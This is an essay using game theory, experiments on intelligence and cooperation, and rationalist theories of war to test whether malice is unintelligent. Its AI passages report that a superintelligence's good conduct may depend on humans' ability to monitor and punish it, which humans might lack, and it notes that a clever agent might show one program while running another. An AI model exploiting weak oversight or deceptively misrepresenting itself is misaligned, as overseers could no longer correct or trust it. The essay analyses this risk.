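# Is malice unintelligent? Whether intelligence by itself leads to good or efficient outcomes

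## The claim that malice is unintelligent, and what it assumes

Those who claim that malice is unintelligent believe that harming others is a mistake a more intelligent agent would not make. They usually argue that harm is wasteful. Fights use up resources, theft discourages future trade, and killing removes people who might have made something useful. They conclude that an agent intelligent enough to see this would look for an arrangement that left more for everyone, including itself. Socrates defends a version of this claim in Plato's *Republic*. It matters again now because, if it holds for minds in general, a highly capable AI would have no reason to be harmful.

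Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, gave a popular version of the claim in a podcast interview, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025). He argued that intelligence brings order to chaos and that more intelligent beings waste less. He concluded that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) would not kill a million people, because that would be "a waste of energy, explosives, money, power and people". His host, Steven Bartlett, asked whether an AI focused on efficiency would also object to the demands people make on health services, and to his having children. Gawdat agreed about the health services, but replied that the objection to children follows only if you assume that life is an inefficiency. That reply is fair, but it weakens his argument, because whether a death counts as waste depends on what the AI is trying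 to achieve, which no principle of least waste can determine.

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An agent that harms another destroys value.
2. So some other outcome was open to the two of them that was better for both, or better for one and no worse for the other.
3. An intelligent agent would have found that outcome and taken a share of the value saved.
4. The harmful agent did not.
5. So the harmful agent was not intelligent.

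*Intelligence* here means skill at achieving one's goals across many situations, whatever the goals are. On that definition, most of the problems are in step 3, though steps 1 and 2 also need fixing.

### Goals, means and results

People who make this argument tend to switch between three claims. The first, about goals, is that intelligent agents do not want to harm anyone. The second, about means, is that they can get whatever they want without harming anyone. The third, about results, is that a group of intelligent agents will reach an outcome that wastes nothing. Gawdat's remark about energy and explosives concerns means. A few minutes later he predicted that an AI ordered to shrink the human population would eventually decide that this was the wrong objective. That is a claim about goals, and a preference for efficiency would not by itself lead the AI to reject the objective.

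The claim about goals has the least support. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), the philosopher David Pearce grants that at first sight benevolence and intelligence are independent, and that a malevolent or callously indifferent superintelligence is a coherent idea. The orthogonality thesis generalizes this first impression, holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pearce, however, is writing about a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a God-like ability to take others' perspectives. This sense of intelligence is richer than skill at achieving goals and already includes something close to empathy. Even so, Pearce does not promise that such a superintelligence would be friendly to humans in particular. He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want a species of meat-eating killers to continue in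 its present form.

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives the claim about means more support. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, accepts for the sake of argument that an artificial general intelligence might have goals at odds with its makers', but argues that it would probably cooperate with humans or avoid them. Chris Santos-Lang also separates goals from means in *Down with the old orthogonality thesis up with the new*. He accepts that an intelligent agent may have evil goals but doubts that evil is ever a useful tool. He cites computer tournaments in dividing scarce resources, where a strategy of taking turns beat strategies of hoarding. A commenter objected that the players in such tournaments are all alike, a problem that more tournaments among equals would not solve. The commenter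 argued that somebody born smart, strong and Pharaoh of Egypt would do well to hoard, "not out of malice, but out of rational calculation".

Good goals and well-chosen means can still lead to bad results. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses well for themselves, but both end up with less than they could have had.

### Some vocabulary, and a small game

Harm has several sources, and in everyday speech people call most of them "malice." In the strict sense, *malice* is wanting another's loss for its own sake. *Predation* is harming another for gain, without wanting the harm itself. *Indifference* is giving another's welfare no weight, as when a builder drains a pond without considering the frogs. A *spiteful act* harms someone else and leaves the actor worse off, whatever the motive.

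The remaining terms are easier to explain with an example of two villages, West and East. Every autumn, each village chooses to trade with the other or raid it. The numbers are sacks of grain gained or lost compared with staying at home, with West's number first.

| | East trades | East raids |
|---|---|---|
| **West trades** | +3, +3 | −4, +4 |
| **West raids** | +4, −4 | −1, −1 |

When both villages trade, the outcome is *positive-sum*, meaning that the gains and losses add up to more than zero, here 6 sacks. When one village raids and the other trades, the outcome is *zero-sum*, because 4 sacks change hands and the total is zero. When both raid, the outcome is *negative-sum*, because together they lose 2 sacks. The game as a whole is not zero-sum, because that would require the gains and losses to add up to zero in every outcome.

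A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Here, both villages raiding is the equilibrium, because if only one village switched to trading, its payoff would fall from −1 to −4. The game is also a *social dilemma*, in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates than if all do.

*Unrealised value* is the gap between what the parties got in total and the most they could have got in total. The maximum here is 6 sacks, so mutual raiding leaves 8 unrealised and a one-sided raid leaves 6. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The one-sided raid is Pareto efficient even though it leaves 6 sacks unrealised. If West raids while East trades, West gets 4 sacks, and every other cell of the table gives West less. No outcome in the table is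 therefore better for both villages, so step 2 of the argument, read literally, is false here.

The claim holds only if we add a move that the table leaves out, in which East gives West some sacks in return for trading. If both trade and East then hands over 2 sacks, West ends with 5 and East with 1, and both are better off than under the raid.

### Where there is nothing to save

The claim cannot be rescued this way in a strictly zero-sum game. If an outcome were not Pareto efficient, another outcome would give one player more and the other no less, so its total would be higher. But every total is zero, so every outcome is Pareto efficient and the unrealised value is always zero. The winner of a chess match, for example, has not destroyed any value that the players could have shared. The same is true for any fixed total, such as a cake of a given size that two people both want all of.

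The argument therefore applies only to zero-sum behaviour in games that are not zero-sum, such as raiding a village that would have traded, or fighting over the cake until half of it is ruined.

The argument works better against greed than against malice in the strict sense, because payoffs are supposed to measure what the agents want. If West wanted nothing except East's loss, every sack East gained would be a loss for West, and the game between them would be zero-sum however much grain trade produced. Milder malice leaves room for a deal, but East has to offer more. If the alternative is the one-sided raid, a West that cares only about its own grain will switch to trade for anything over 1 sack, and East would rather give up anything up to 7 than suffer the raid. If West also counts each sack East loses as a sack gained, East must offer more than 4. As the malice grows, this minimum rises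 towards 7, the point at which East might as well accept the raid.

### Cipolla's bandits

The best-known scheme for calling harm stupid comes from *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, a pamphlet that Carlo Cipolla, who taught economics at Berkeley, wrote as a joke for his friends. *The Sixth Law of Stupidity* (2021) describes its tone as tongue-in-cheek and its core as a simple model of two people making a transaction. Tom acts, and Cipolla records what Tom and Dick each gain or lose. The perfect bandit's figures below are Cipolla's, in pounds, and the others are only examples.

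| What Tom is | Tom | Dick | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | +60 | +40 | +100 |
| Bandit "with overtones of intelligence" | +100 | −60 | +40 |
| Perfect bandit | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Bandit "with overtones of stupidity" | +50 | −200 | −150 |
| Helpless | −40 | +60 | +20 |
| Stupid | 0 | −100 | −100 |

Cipolla's bandits are a problem for step 1, the claim that harm destroys value. A perfect bandit gains exactly what his victim loses, such as 100 pounds, and Cipolla says that a society of such people would stagnate but suffer no major disaster. A bandit who gains more than his victim loses even adds to the total. So "destroys value" has to mean that the total is lower than the best one available, rather than lower than before. Whether it is depends on whether Tom and Dick could have done something better together. Cipolla does think that most real bandits gain less than their victims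 lose, as when someone kills you to rob you of fifty pounds.

By Cipolla's definition, anyone whose actions leave another person worse off is not intelligent. That makes the claim that malice is unintelligent true by definition but useless for prediction, because nobody can tell whether a person is intelligent until the results of their actions are known. The definition does not depend on cleverness in the ordinary sense. Cipolla's Second Law is that the probability of being stupid is independent of every other characteristic a person has, and he reports, deadpan, finding the same fraction of stupid people among Nobel laureates as among manual workers.

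*Cipolla's game* (Kuperman, Bárcenas and Kuperman, 2019) points out that Cipolla's terms do not refer to cognitive ability, and then models his types as strategies in an evolutionary game. Each type gives itself a payoff *p* and gives its partner a payoff *q*, so a player's total from a meeting is its own *p* plus its partner's *q*. In one set-up, the intelligent type has *p* = 1 and *q* = 1, and the bandit has *p* = 1.2 and *q* = −1. Two intelligent players get 2 each, and two bandits get 0.2 each. When a bandit meets an intelligent player, the bandit gets 2.2 and the intelligent player gets 0.

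Since a player cannot affect its partner's *q*, the type with the highest *p* earns the most against any given partner. Banditry is the only strict Nash equilibrium (any player who switches alone earns less). Kuperman and colleagues show that if everybody can meet everybody and higher-earning strategies spread, the whole population turns bandit, and each player earns 0.2 when it could have earned 2. The intelligent type can survive when players meet only their neighbours and form clusters, provided that the bandit's *p* stays below about 2. The players don't think; they copy whoever earns most. But the model does separate Cipolla's "intelligent" from "good at getting what one wants", because bandits earn more than intelligent players in a mixed population.

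In one passage Cipolla departs from his own definition. He writes that the bandit wants a plus on his account and is "not intelligent enough to devise ways of obtaining the plus" while giving you a plus too. Cipolla is now treating intelligence as an ability, and he is making a factual claim that such ways existed and that a cleverer bandit would have found them and come out at least as well. He offers no evidence for this claim, and he even calls the bandit's conduct rational, if nastily so.

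### The step that needs proof

The claim needs proof that the agent could have obtained a share of the value saved. This is easy to prove under ideal conditions. The one-sided raid leaves West with 4 and East with −4, and trade would have produced 6 more in total. If each village gets what it had under the raid plus half of the 6, West has 7 and East has −1, so both are better off. The parties can split any unrealised value this way, as long as grain can change hands, promises are binding, both sides know the numbers, and bargaining uses up less value than it saves. Under those conditions, an intelligent raider would always agree to peace in exchange for grain instead of raiding.

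The situation is different without binding promises. East promises 4 sacks after the harvest if West disbands its raiders now. Once the raiders have gone home, East has no reason to deliver the sacks, and West is intelligent enough to foresee this. The villages lack *commitment*, which means binding oneself to a future action in a way that others can rely on.

*Private information*, something relevant that one party knows and the other cannot check, does similar damage. East knows how much grain it has and has an incentive to understate it. West may ask for too much, or it may raid because it does not believe East when East truthfully says it has little.

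Repeated dealings can take the place of a contract if the parties care enough about the future. The *discount factor*, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a gain of 3 sacks next year is worth as much as 2.7 now. At δ = 0.1 it is worth only 0.3, so the threat of losing next year's trade has little force. A low δ can be an accurate judgment rather than a failure of intelligence, for example when one of the villages is about to move away.

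More intelligence would help with some of this, since clever villages might think of exchanging hostages, taking deposits or inspecting granaries. But it would also make East a better liar and West a better raider, so the net effect could be good or bad. If West is indifferent to East, East's losses matter to West only because of what East can give or do to prevent them.

### Thieves and devils

Two much older texts contain the argument, in its better and worse forms. In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Thrasymachus maintains that complete injustice is more advantageous than justice, and that unjust men are intelligent if they can practice it on the scale of whole cities. Socrates first replies that injustice is ignorance. A musician tuning a lyre does not try to outdo another musician, whereas an ignorant person tries to outdo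 everyone. The unjust man does too, so he is like the ignorant person. Shorey accepts the conclusion but calls the argument a verbal fallacy in his notes. It relies on a Greek word that covers both overdoing a thing and taking more than one's share. Two musicians can both find a string's right tension without taking anything from each other, but two men who want the same money usually can't both get it.

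Socrates then makes a better argument. He asks whether a city, an army or a gang of thieves could accomplish anything if its members wronged one another, and Thrasymachus admits that it could not. Socrates concludes that any band of wrongdoers that ever succeeded must have had some justice among its members, which kept them from attacking each other while they attacked their victims. This is a sound point about means, since predators need to cooperate. But their cooperation doesn't protect the people they rob, because a gang whose members treat each other fairly robs them more effectively.

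Immanuel Kant's version is about results. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay on peace, he answers the complaint that a republic would need a nation of angels. He says people could solve the problem of organising a state "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?* (Bark, 2025) quotes a translation that reads "if only they possess understanding". Each devil needs general laws for his own preservation but secretly hopes to exempt himself from them. The task is to design a constitution under which these private intentions check one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had none, without having to become morally better.

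In the village game, a fine of 4 sacks for every raid would lead both villages to trade, so neither would ever pay it. With the fine, raiding brings 0 sacks if the other village trades, compared with 3 for trading, and −5 if the other village raids, compared with −4 for trading. But this result comes from coercive law, which the devils' intelligence only helps them to design, and the law works only if somebody can collect the fine from both villages. If nobody can collect from West, West goes back to raiding, and East, still facing the fine, does best to keep trading and lose 4 sacks a year.

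Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examine this weakness in the case of AI. They consider three ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour: behaving well might serve the agent's other goals, it might become a lasting disposition, or the agent might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge all three insufficient or unlikely for a highly intelligent AI unless its makers design for them. According to Lincoln Cannon's account of a talk by Fox, *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), benevolence that serves an agent's other goals depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward the agent, and humans may be unable to do this with a superintelligence.

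## The prisoner's dilemma: rational players, a worse result for both

The village game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker named it in a Stanford lecture about two prisoners, each of whom can keep quiet or testify against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Howard Raiffa, who ran early experiments on the game, as saying that economists "probably knew for a long time before 1950" that players who each choose their best strategy can end up with a Pareto-inefficient result.

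### One round

Keeping quiet counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and testifying counts as defecting. The players, Ann and Bob, each want as many points as possible. The table lists Ann's points first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for her either way, and Bob can reason the same way about her. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

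Even predicting Bob's choice perfectly would not help Ann, because she gets more points by defecting whatever he does. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *p*, she can expect an average of 3*p* points from cooperating and 1 + 4*p* from defecting. Defecting is ahead by 1 + *p*, which is positive for any *p*.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium and the only one of its four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. The players miss out on 4 of the 6 points they could have had between them. So a group of perfectly intelligent agents can waste most of what is available to them. Step 3 of the argument, that an intelligent agent would have found the better outcome and taken a share, therefore fails here.

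This result doesn't require malice. Ann defects because she is indifferent to Bob's points. If she valued each of his points at least two-thirds as much as one of her own, cooperating would be at least as good for her whatever he did, and the dilemma would disappear. But that would be a change in her goals. If she became more intelligent and kept the same goals, she would still defect, while two people too confused to see the advantage of defecting might get 3 points each.

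Some people reply that two perfect reasoners who face the same table must reach the same decision. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each or 1 each, so both should cooperate. But Ann's choice does not cause Bob's. If this argument has persuaded him to cooperate, she gets 5 by defecting. Decision theorists still disagree about whether this objection holds for exact copies of one mind. For two strangers who know only that the other is clever, the argument requires far more similarity than intelligence alone provides.

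### What retaliation can achieve

Now let Ann and Bob play round after round with no fixed end. Each adopts a strategy that game theorists call *grim trigger*: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. As long as both cooperate, Ann gets 3 points in every round. Future rounds count for less, by the discount factor δ, so the whole stream is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

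If she defects now, she gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. The same result follows without algebra. If Ann defects, she gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.5, her loss equals her gain, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so all the later rounds together count as much as today.

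Bob's threat is also credible, because once both players expect permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

This is the best case for the claim that harm is unintelligent. At δ = 0.9, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner yields 30 points and defecting yields 14, so a player who wants points but defects has made a mistake that a more intelligent player would have avoided. At δ = 0.4, cooperating yields 5 points and defecting about 5.7, so a more intelligent player would defect. We can also read δ as the probability of another round, which a player's intelligence does not change.

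The threshold of 0.5 comes from a more general formula, which divides the gain from defecting on a cooperator (here 5 − 3) by the gap between the payoff from that defection and the payoff under retaliation (here 5 − 1). A player whom retaliation barely hurts has little incentive to cooperate, however well she reasons. If mutual defection gave Ann 2 points instead of 1, she would need a δ of at least two-thirds. If it gave her 3, she would need a δ of 1, which is impossible for anyone who discounts the future at all.

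Gentler forms of retaliation require more patience. Under *tit for tat*, Bob copies Ann's previous move. She can then defect once, accept one round of punishment and go back to cooperating, which brings her 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3. Defecting benefits her unless 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so cooperation needs a δ of at least two-thirds. Grim trigger works at a lower δ because its punishment is so severe, but a single accidental defection leaves the pair with 4 fewer points in every round from then on.

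### A last round that both players know

If Ann and Bob know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, then in theory they never cooperate. In round 100 both defect, because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round 99 will change round 100, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every round before it. They finish with 100 points each, instead of the 300 each would have earned by cooperating in every round.

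Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and it is a problem for the view that intelligence removes waste. Two players who can think only two or three rounds ahead might cooperate for most of the game and collect nearly 300 points each, about three times as many as players who follow the argument all the way back to the first round.

Philosophers have questioned whether backward induction works even for ideal players. Suppose Ann and Bob have cooperated for 49 rounds. The argument implies that rational players would never do this, so it is unclear what either should believe about the other in round 50. Jordan Howard Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, defends the reasoning against this objection, but stresses that it has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players. That fits Raiffa's informal experiments around 1950, in which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia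 of Philosophy, neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction would predict.

### Many equilibria, most of them wasteful

Grim trigger is an example of a much more general result, called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it before anybody published it. For any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of play, and that gives each player more than they could secure alone, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game produces those payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting, so the condition is only that both average more than 1.

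An outcome of three points each meets that condition, which is why people cite the theorem as good news. But much worse arrangements also meet it, including the kind an extortionist would look for. Suppose Ann defects in every odd round and cooperates in every even one, while Bob always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. Ann averages 4 points a round and Bob 1.5. Bob accepts this because permanent defection would give him only 1 point a round. If δ is at least 0.85, neither player gains by breaking the pattern.

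The players can also get stuck in a pattern that is bad for both. Suppose they repeatedly defect for nine rounds and cooperate in the tenth, with the same threat enforcing the pattern. Each averages 1.2 points per round, so together they miss out on 3.6 of the possible 6. This is an equilibrium for players with a δ of 0.94. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every δ, because if the other player defects regardless, a player who tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and gains nothing later.

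So patience makes cooperation possible without making it likely. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* lists discounting, random end dates and infinite repetition among the things that do not satisfactorily solve the problem, and cites the folk theorem to explain why. More intelligent players may be better at noticing that they are in a bad equilibrium, but they can escape it only if both change strategy together.

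This also makes it hard to judge players' intelligence from how they behave. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that almost any behavior over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with perfect equilibrium, in which players would actually carry out their threats. If Ann and Bob defect on each other twenty times in a row, an observer cannot conclude that either of them is reasoning badly. The last step of the argument makes the same invalid inference, from "the agent did harm and value was lost" to "the agent was not intelligent".

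### Players who can bind themselves or read each other

Retaliation requires future rounds, but conditional commitment can work in a single round. An unconditional promise to cooperate would be useless to Ann even if it were binding, because Bob would defect and take the 5 points. She needs a binding promise to cooperate if Bob cooperates. But if Bob makes the same promise, the two promises can be circular, with each player's action depending on the other's and nothing determining what either will do.

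In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Kalai and colleagues construct a model of conditional commitments that avoids this circularity. They prove that a single commitment game can produce, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. Participation is voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without any commitment. For Ann and Bob, 3 points each is therefore an equilibrium outcome, with no second round and no δ. Lopsided splits and wasteful outcomes are also equilibria, as in the folk theorem for repeated games.

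Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) gets a similar result with computer programs. Ann and Bob each hand in a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Ann's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Bob hands in the same program, both players get 3. If he hands in anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. The same is true for Ann if Bob hands in this program, so neither has a reason to switch.

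A program this simple has almost no intelligence, yet it does better than two brilliant players who cannot inspect each other's reasoning. But it is fragile, because an extra space in Bob's text would make Ann's program defect. It also depends on Bob running the program he shows Ann, and a cleverer Bob might look for a way to show her one program and run another.

Reading a program's text may not reveal everything its owner knows. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* points out that earlier work on transparent agents had neglected the losses that private information causes. It adds a device that lets an agent reveal what it knows only if the other does something in return, and proves that under certain conditions the players can then reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. So agents have a way out of the dilemma if they can make themselves readable and bind themselves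 to what the other reads. Intelligence may help an agent build such devices, but it doesn't guarantee that the other side can check them.

### What cleverer students do

Real people might behave differently from these ideal players. *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?* quotes a passage whose writers suspect that intelligence is more useful for defecting than for cooperating, because defection requires trickery and deception. The post then cites a study by the economist Garett Jones that found the opposite.

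*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) collects repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003, and compares their results with each university's average score on the SAT, the admissions test. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in the average. Jones suggests that more intelligent groups are more patient and more perceptive, two qualities that Robert Axelrod recommended to anyone who wants to create cooperation.

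An obvious weakness of the comparison is that it uses universities' average scores instead of the players' own, and universities with high averages also differ from others in wealth, culture and much else. Jones reports that the result holds up under a variety of robustness checks, but an experiment that sorts the players themselves is better evidence.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016; final version 2019) ran an experiment with repeated games in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. On the first day, students took a Raven test of reasoning ability, in which they picked the missing pieces of visual patterns. Two days later they came back to play for money. The experimenters put those who had scored above the median in one session and the rest in another, without telling them why. Students played anonymously with a random partner, and after each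 round the computer decided at random whether the pair would play again. When a pair's game ended, each student got a new partner.

Mutual cooperation paid 48 units each and mutual defection 25. A player who defected on a cooperator got 50, and the cooperator got 12. The temptation to defect was therefore only 2 units, and by the formula above grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any δ of 0.08 or more. The chance of another round was 0.75 in one set of sessions, with 130 students, and 0.5 in another, with 110 students.

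At 0.75, the two groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the higher scorers ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40 per cent. Much of the gap arose because lower scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 extra units immediately but lost them far more later. If anything, the higher scorers punished defectors more reliably than the lower scorers did.

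At 0.5 most of the difference disappeared. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers, where it rose. The table gives estimates by Proto and colleagues from the last five games the students played. The final column shows how far the average player fell short of the 48 units that mutual cooperation would have paid.

| Chance of another round | Group | Players who always defect | Units per round | Shortfall |
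|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Higher scorers | 4% | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | Lower scorers | 44% | 33.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | Higher scorers | 60% | 30.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | Lower scorers | 77% | 27.3 | 20.8 |

The higher scorers at 0.5 earned less than the lower scorers at 0.75. Higher scorers could cooperate almost perfectly at 0.75, and cooperation was still an equilibrium at 0.5, but most of them settled on defecting there. This wasn't stupid, because given how the others in the room were playing, always defecting earned 29.97 units and the conditional strategies earned 30.24, which is practically the same. The group as a whole did badly, and no member could have done much about it alone.

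Intelligence made no difference to several other results. The two groups cooperated equally often in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma. Their answers also did not differ when the experimenters asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. In the stag hunt, a game in which nobody can gain by defecting on a cooperator, both groups quickly reached full cooperation and stayed there. If the more intelligent students had simply been kinder, they should have cooperated more in at least the first round of the prisoner's dilemma. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, did make a difference in that round. Cooperation started about 10 percentage points higher in sessions of more agreeable students, but the advantage mostly faded with experience.

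In this experiment, intelligence helped students carry out a profitable strategy when they could expect enough future rounds to make it profitable. The first-round result, the questionnaire and the 0.5 sessions all count against the idea that intelligence changed what they wanted.

### Mixed company

People in everyday life rarely sort themselves by test score, so Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared sessions separated by score with mixed ones. They used 214 participants in Heidelberg, the same payoffs and a 0.75 chance of another round. Test scores again had no effect on the first round. Over the first 20 games, lower scorers in separated sessions earned about 5.6 units a round less than players in mixed sessions, and higher scorers in separated sessions earned about 2.5 units more. Mixing raised average earnings.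 Lower scorers gained and higher scorers lost a little, though the higher scorers' loss was no longer significant after the twentieth game.

In mixed groups, the higher scorers also became less willing to go back to cooperating after a partner had defected on them. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which less intelligent players make more errors in carrying out their strategies, and strategies that punish defection more strictly do better when the population makes more errors.

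Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher-scoring players had less trust in lower-scoring partners. In a version of the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which players want to agree but each prefers a different agreement, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred. This is weak evidence that people who think they have an advantage will use it, but it doesn't suggest malice.

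Results from other games are mixed. Proto and colleagues cite a one-off trust game in which people with higher scores handed over more money at the start, although under standard theory a selfish player should hand over nothing. They also cite experiments on the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. People who were better at backward induction played closer to the theoretical prediction of stopping early and forgoing the gains from continuing.

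### Crime, and minds that are not human

The prisoner's dilemma experiments provide little evidence on whether intelligent people are less likely to want to hurt others. People with higher IQs tend to be less violent and to commit fewer crimes. That correlation may seem more directly relevant, but it does not show that intelligence makes people kinder.

Conviction statistics count only convicted offenders, and cleverer offenders may be better at avoiding conviction. Violent crime is also a poor way for most people to get what they want, especially for people who could earn a good wage legally. Someone who cares no more than others do about the people he could harm may stay out of prison because he has better options. Crime statistics also exclude harm that is legal.

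It is harder still to draw conclusions about nonhuman minds. One of the first reactions to Jones's result on the forum LessWrong, *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, was that the sample covers only a narrow group of humans, so it has no implications for AI or intelligent aliens that lack human motivations. That seems right about goals. The students in all these experiments differed in their test scores but had much the same range of human feelings, including some sympathy and some dislike of being hated. A correlation among them cannot show what intelligence does in a mind without those feelings.

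The arithmetic of retaliation does carry over, because it doesn't depend on what the points stand for. But it applies only under certain conditions, which the experimenters had ensured. Every student faced a partner with the same two choices and the same power to punish, and nobody could change the rules. The calculation would be different for a player who could escape punishment or end the game after taking the 5 points, and more intelligence would help that player see the difference.

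## War between calculating opponents

War is the standard example of a negative-sum interaction. Both sides lose lives and money, and they still have to divide whatever they were fighting over. If they had agreed on the same division beforehand, they could have avoided those losses. War therefore seems to support the claim that harm is unintelligent. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why wars happen even between states whose leaders understand that fighting is wasteful.

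Fearon allows that leaders are sometimes irrational, and that those who order a war often leave others to suffer the harm. He sets both explanations aside and treats each state as a single rational agent that takes no pleasure in fighting.

### The settlement that both sides prefer

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side uses up resources worth 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Together they expect 80, which is 20 less than the prize is worth. Any split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both of them than war.

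In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, then both prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. This *bargaining range* is as wide as the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares little about a province has a high cost of war even if it expects few casualties.

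The fact that both sides expect to gain therefore doesn't explain war, though people often say it does. In the example both sides expect to gain from fighting, and both would still prefer a 60–40 split. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops states from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they would accept the losses of a war when they could divide the prize without any.

Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the prize is divisible, and that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. A leader who would rather toss a coin for everything than take half resembles a compulsive gambler, and Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, except possibly Hitler. Under these three assumptions, war satisfies the first two steps of the argument that malice is unintelligent, because it destroys value and a better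 outcome exists for both sides. The difficulty is again in step 3, finding that outcome and getting a share of it.

### A gamble that sometimes ends in war

Now suppose that the war would cost B either 10 or 40, and only B knows which. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A low-cost B expects 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting, and a high-cost B expects 40 − 40 = 0. Assume that B accepts any offer at least as good as war.

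A can offer B 30, which B always accepts, and keep 70. Or A can offer nothing. A high-cost B accepts this and A keeps the whole 100, but a low-cost B fights and A can expect only 50. Offers in between are pointless, because a low-cost B would still refuse them and a high-cost B would have accepted less. If *q* is the probability that B's cost is high, offering nothing brings A an average of

100*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 + 50*q*,

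which is more than 70 whenever *q* is above 0.4.

At *q* = 0.5, A expects 75 from the harsh offer and 70 from the generous one, so it makes the harsh offer, and half the time war follows. A then wishes it had offered 30, but both sides made the best decision they could with what they knew. A would have made the same offer if it were more intelligent, and whether war follows depends only on which type of B it faces. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, similarly argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war comes close to explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads.

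A can't learn B's costs of war by asking. Even if they were high, B would claim they were low, because A would then offer 30 instead of nothing. A knows this and ignores the answer. Fearon proves that in his model, as long as A does not choose its demands at random, announcements that carry no penalty for lying change neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

He finds the same problem in July 1914. Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to give them whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want to reveal how strongly Germany was backing Austria.

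States can make their threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. But mobilisation is convincing because it creates a real risk of war, so trying to correct the other side's mistaken doubts this way can start the fighting.

### Disagreements about who would win

The two sides may also disagree about their chances. If both were certain of victory in the example, each would expect 90 from war, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. Fearon argues that Japan could not use this knowledge to get a better settlement, because Russia would not have believed mere claims, and explaining the plan of attack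 would have made it less likely to work.

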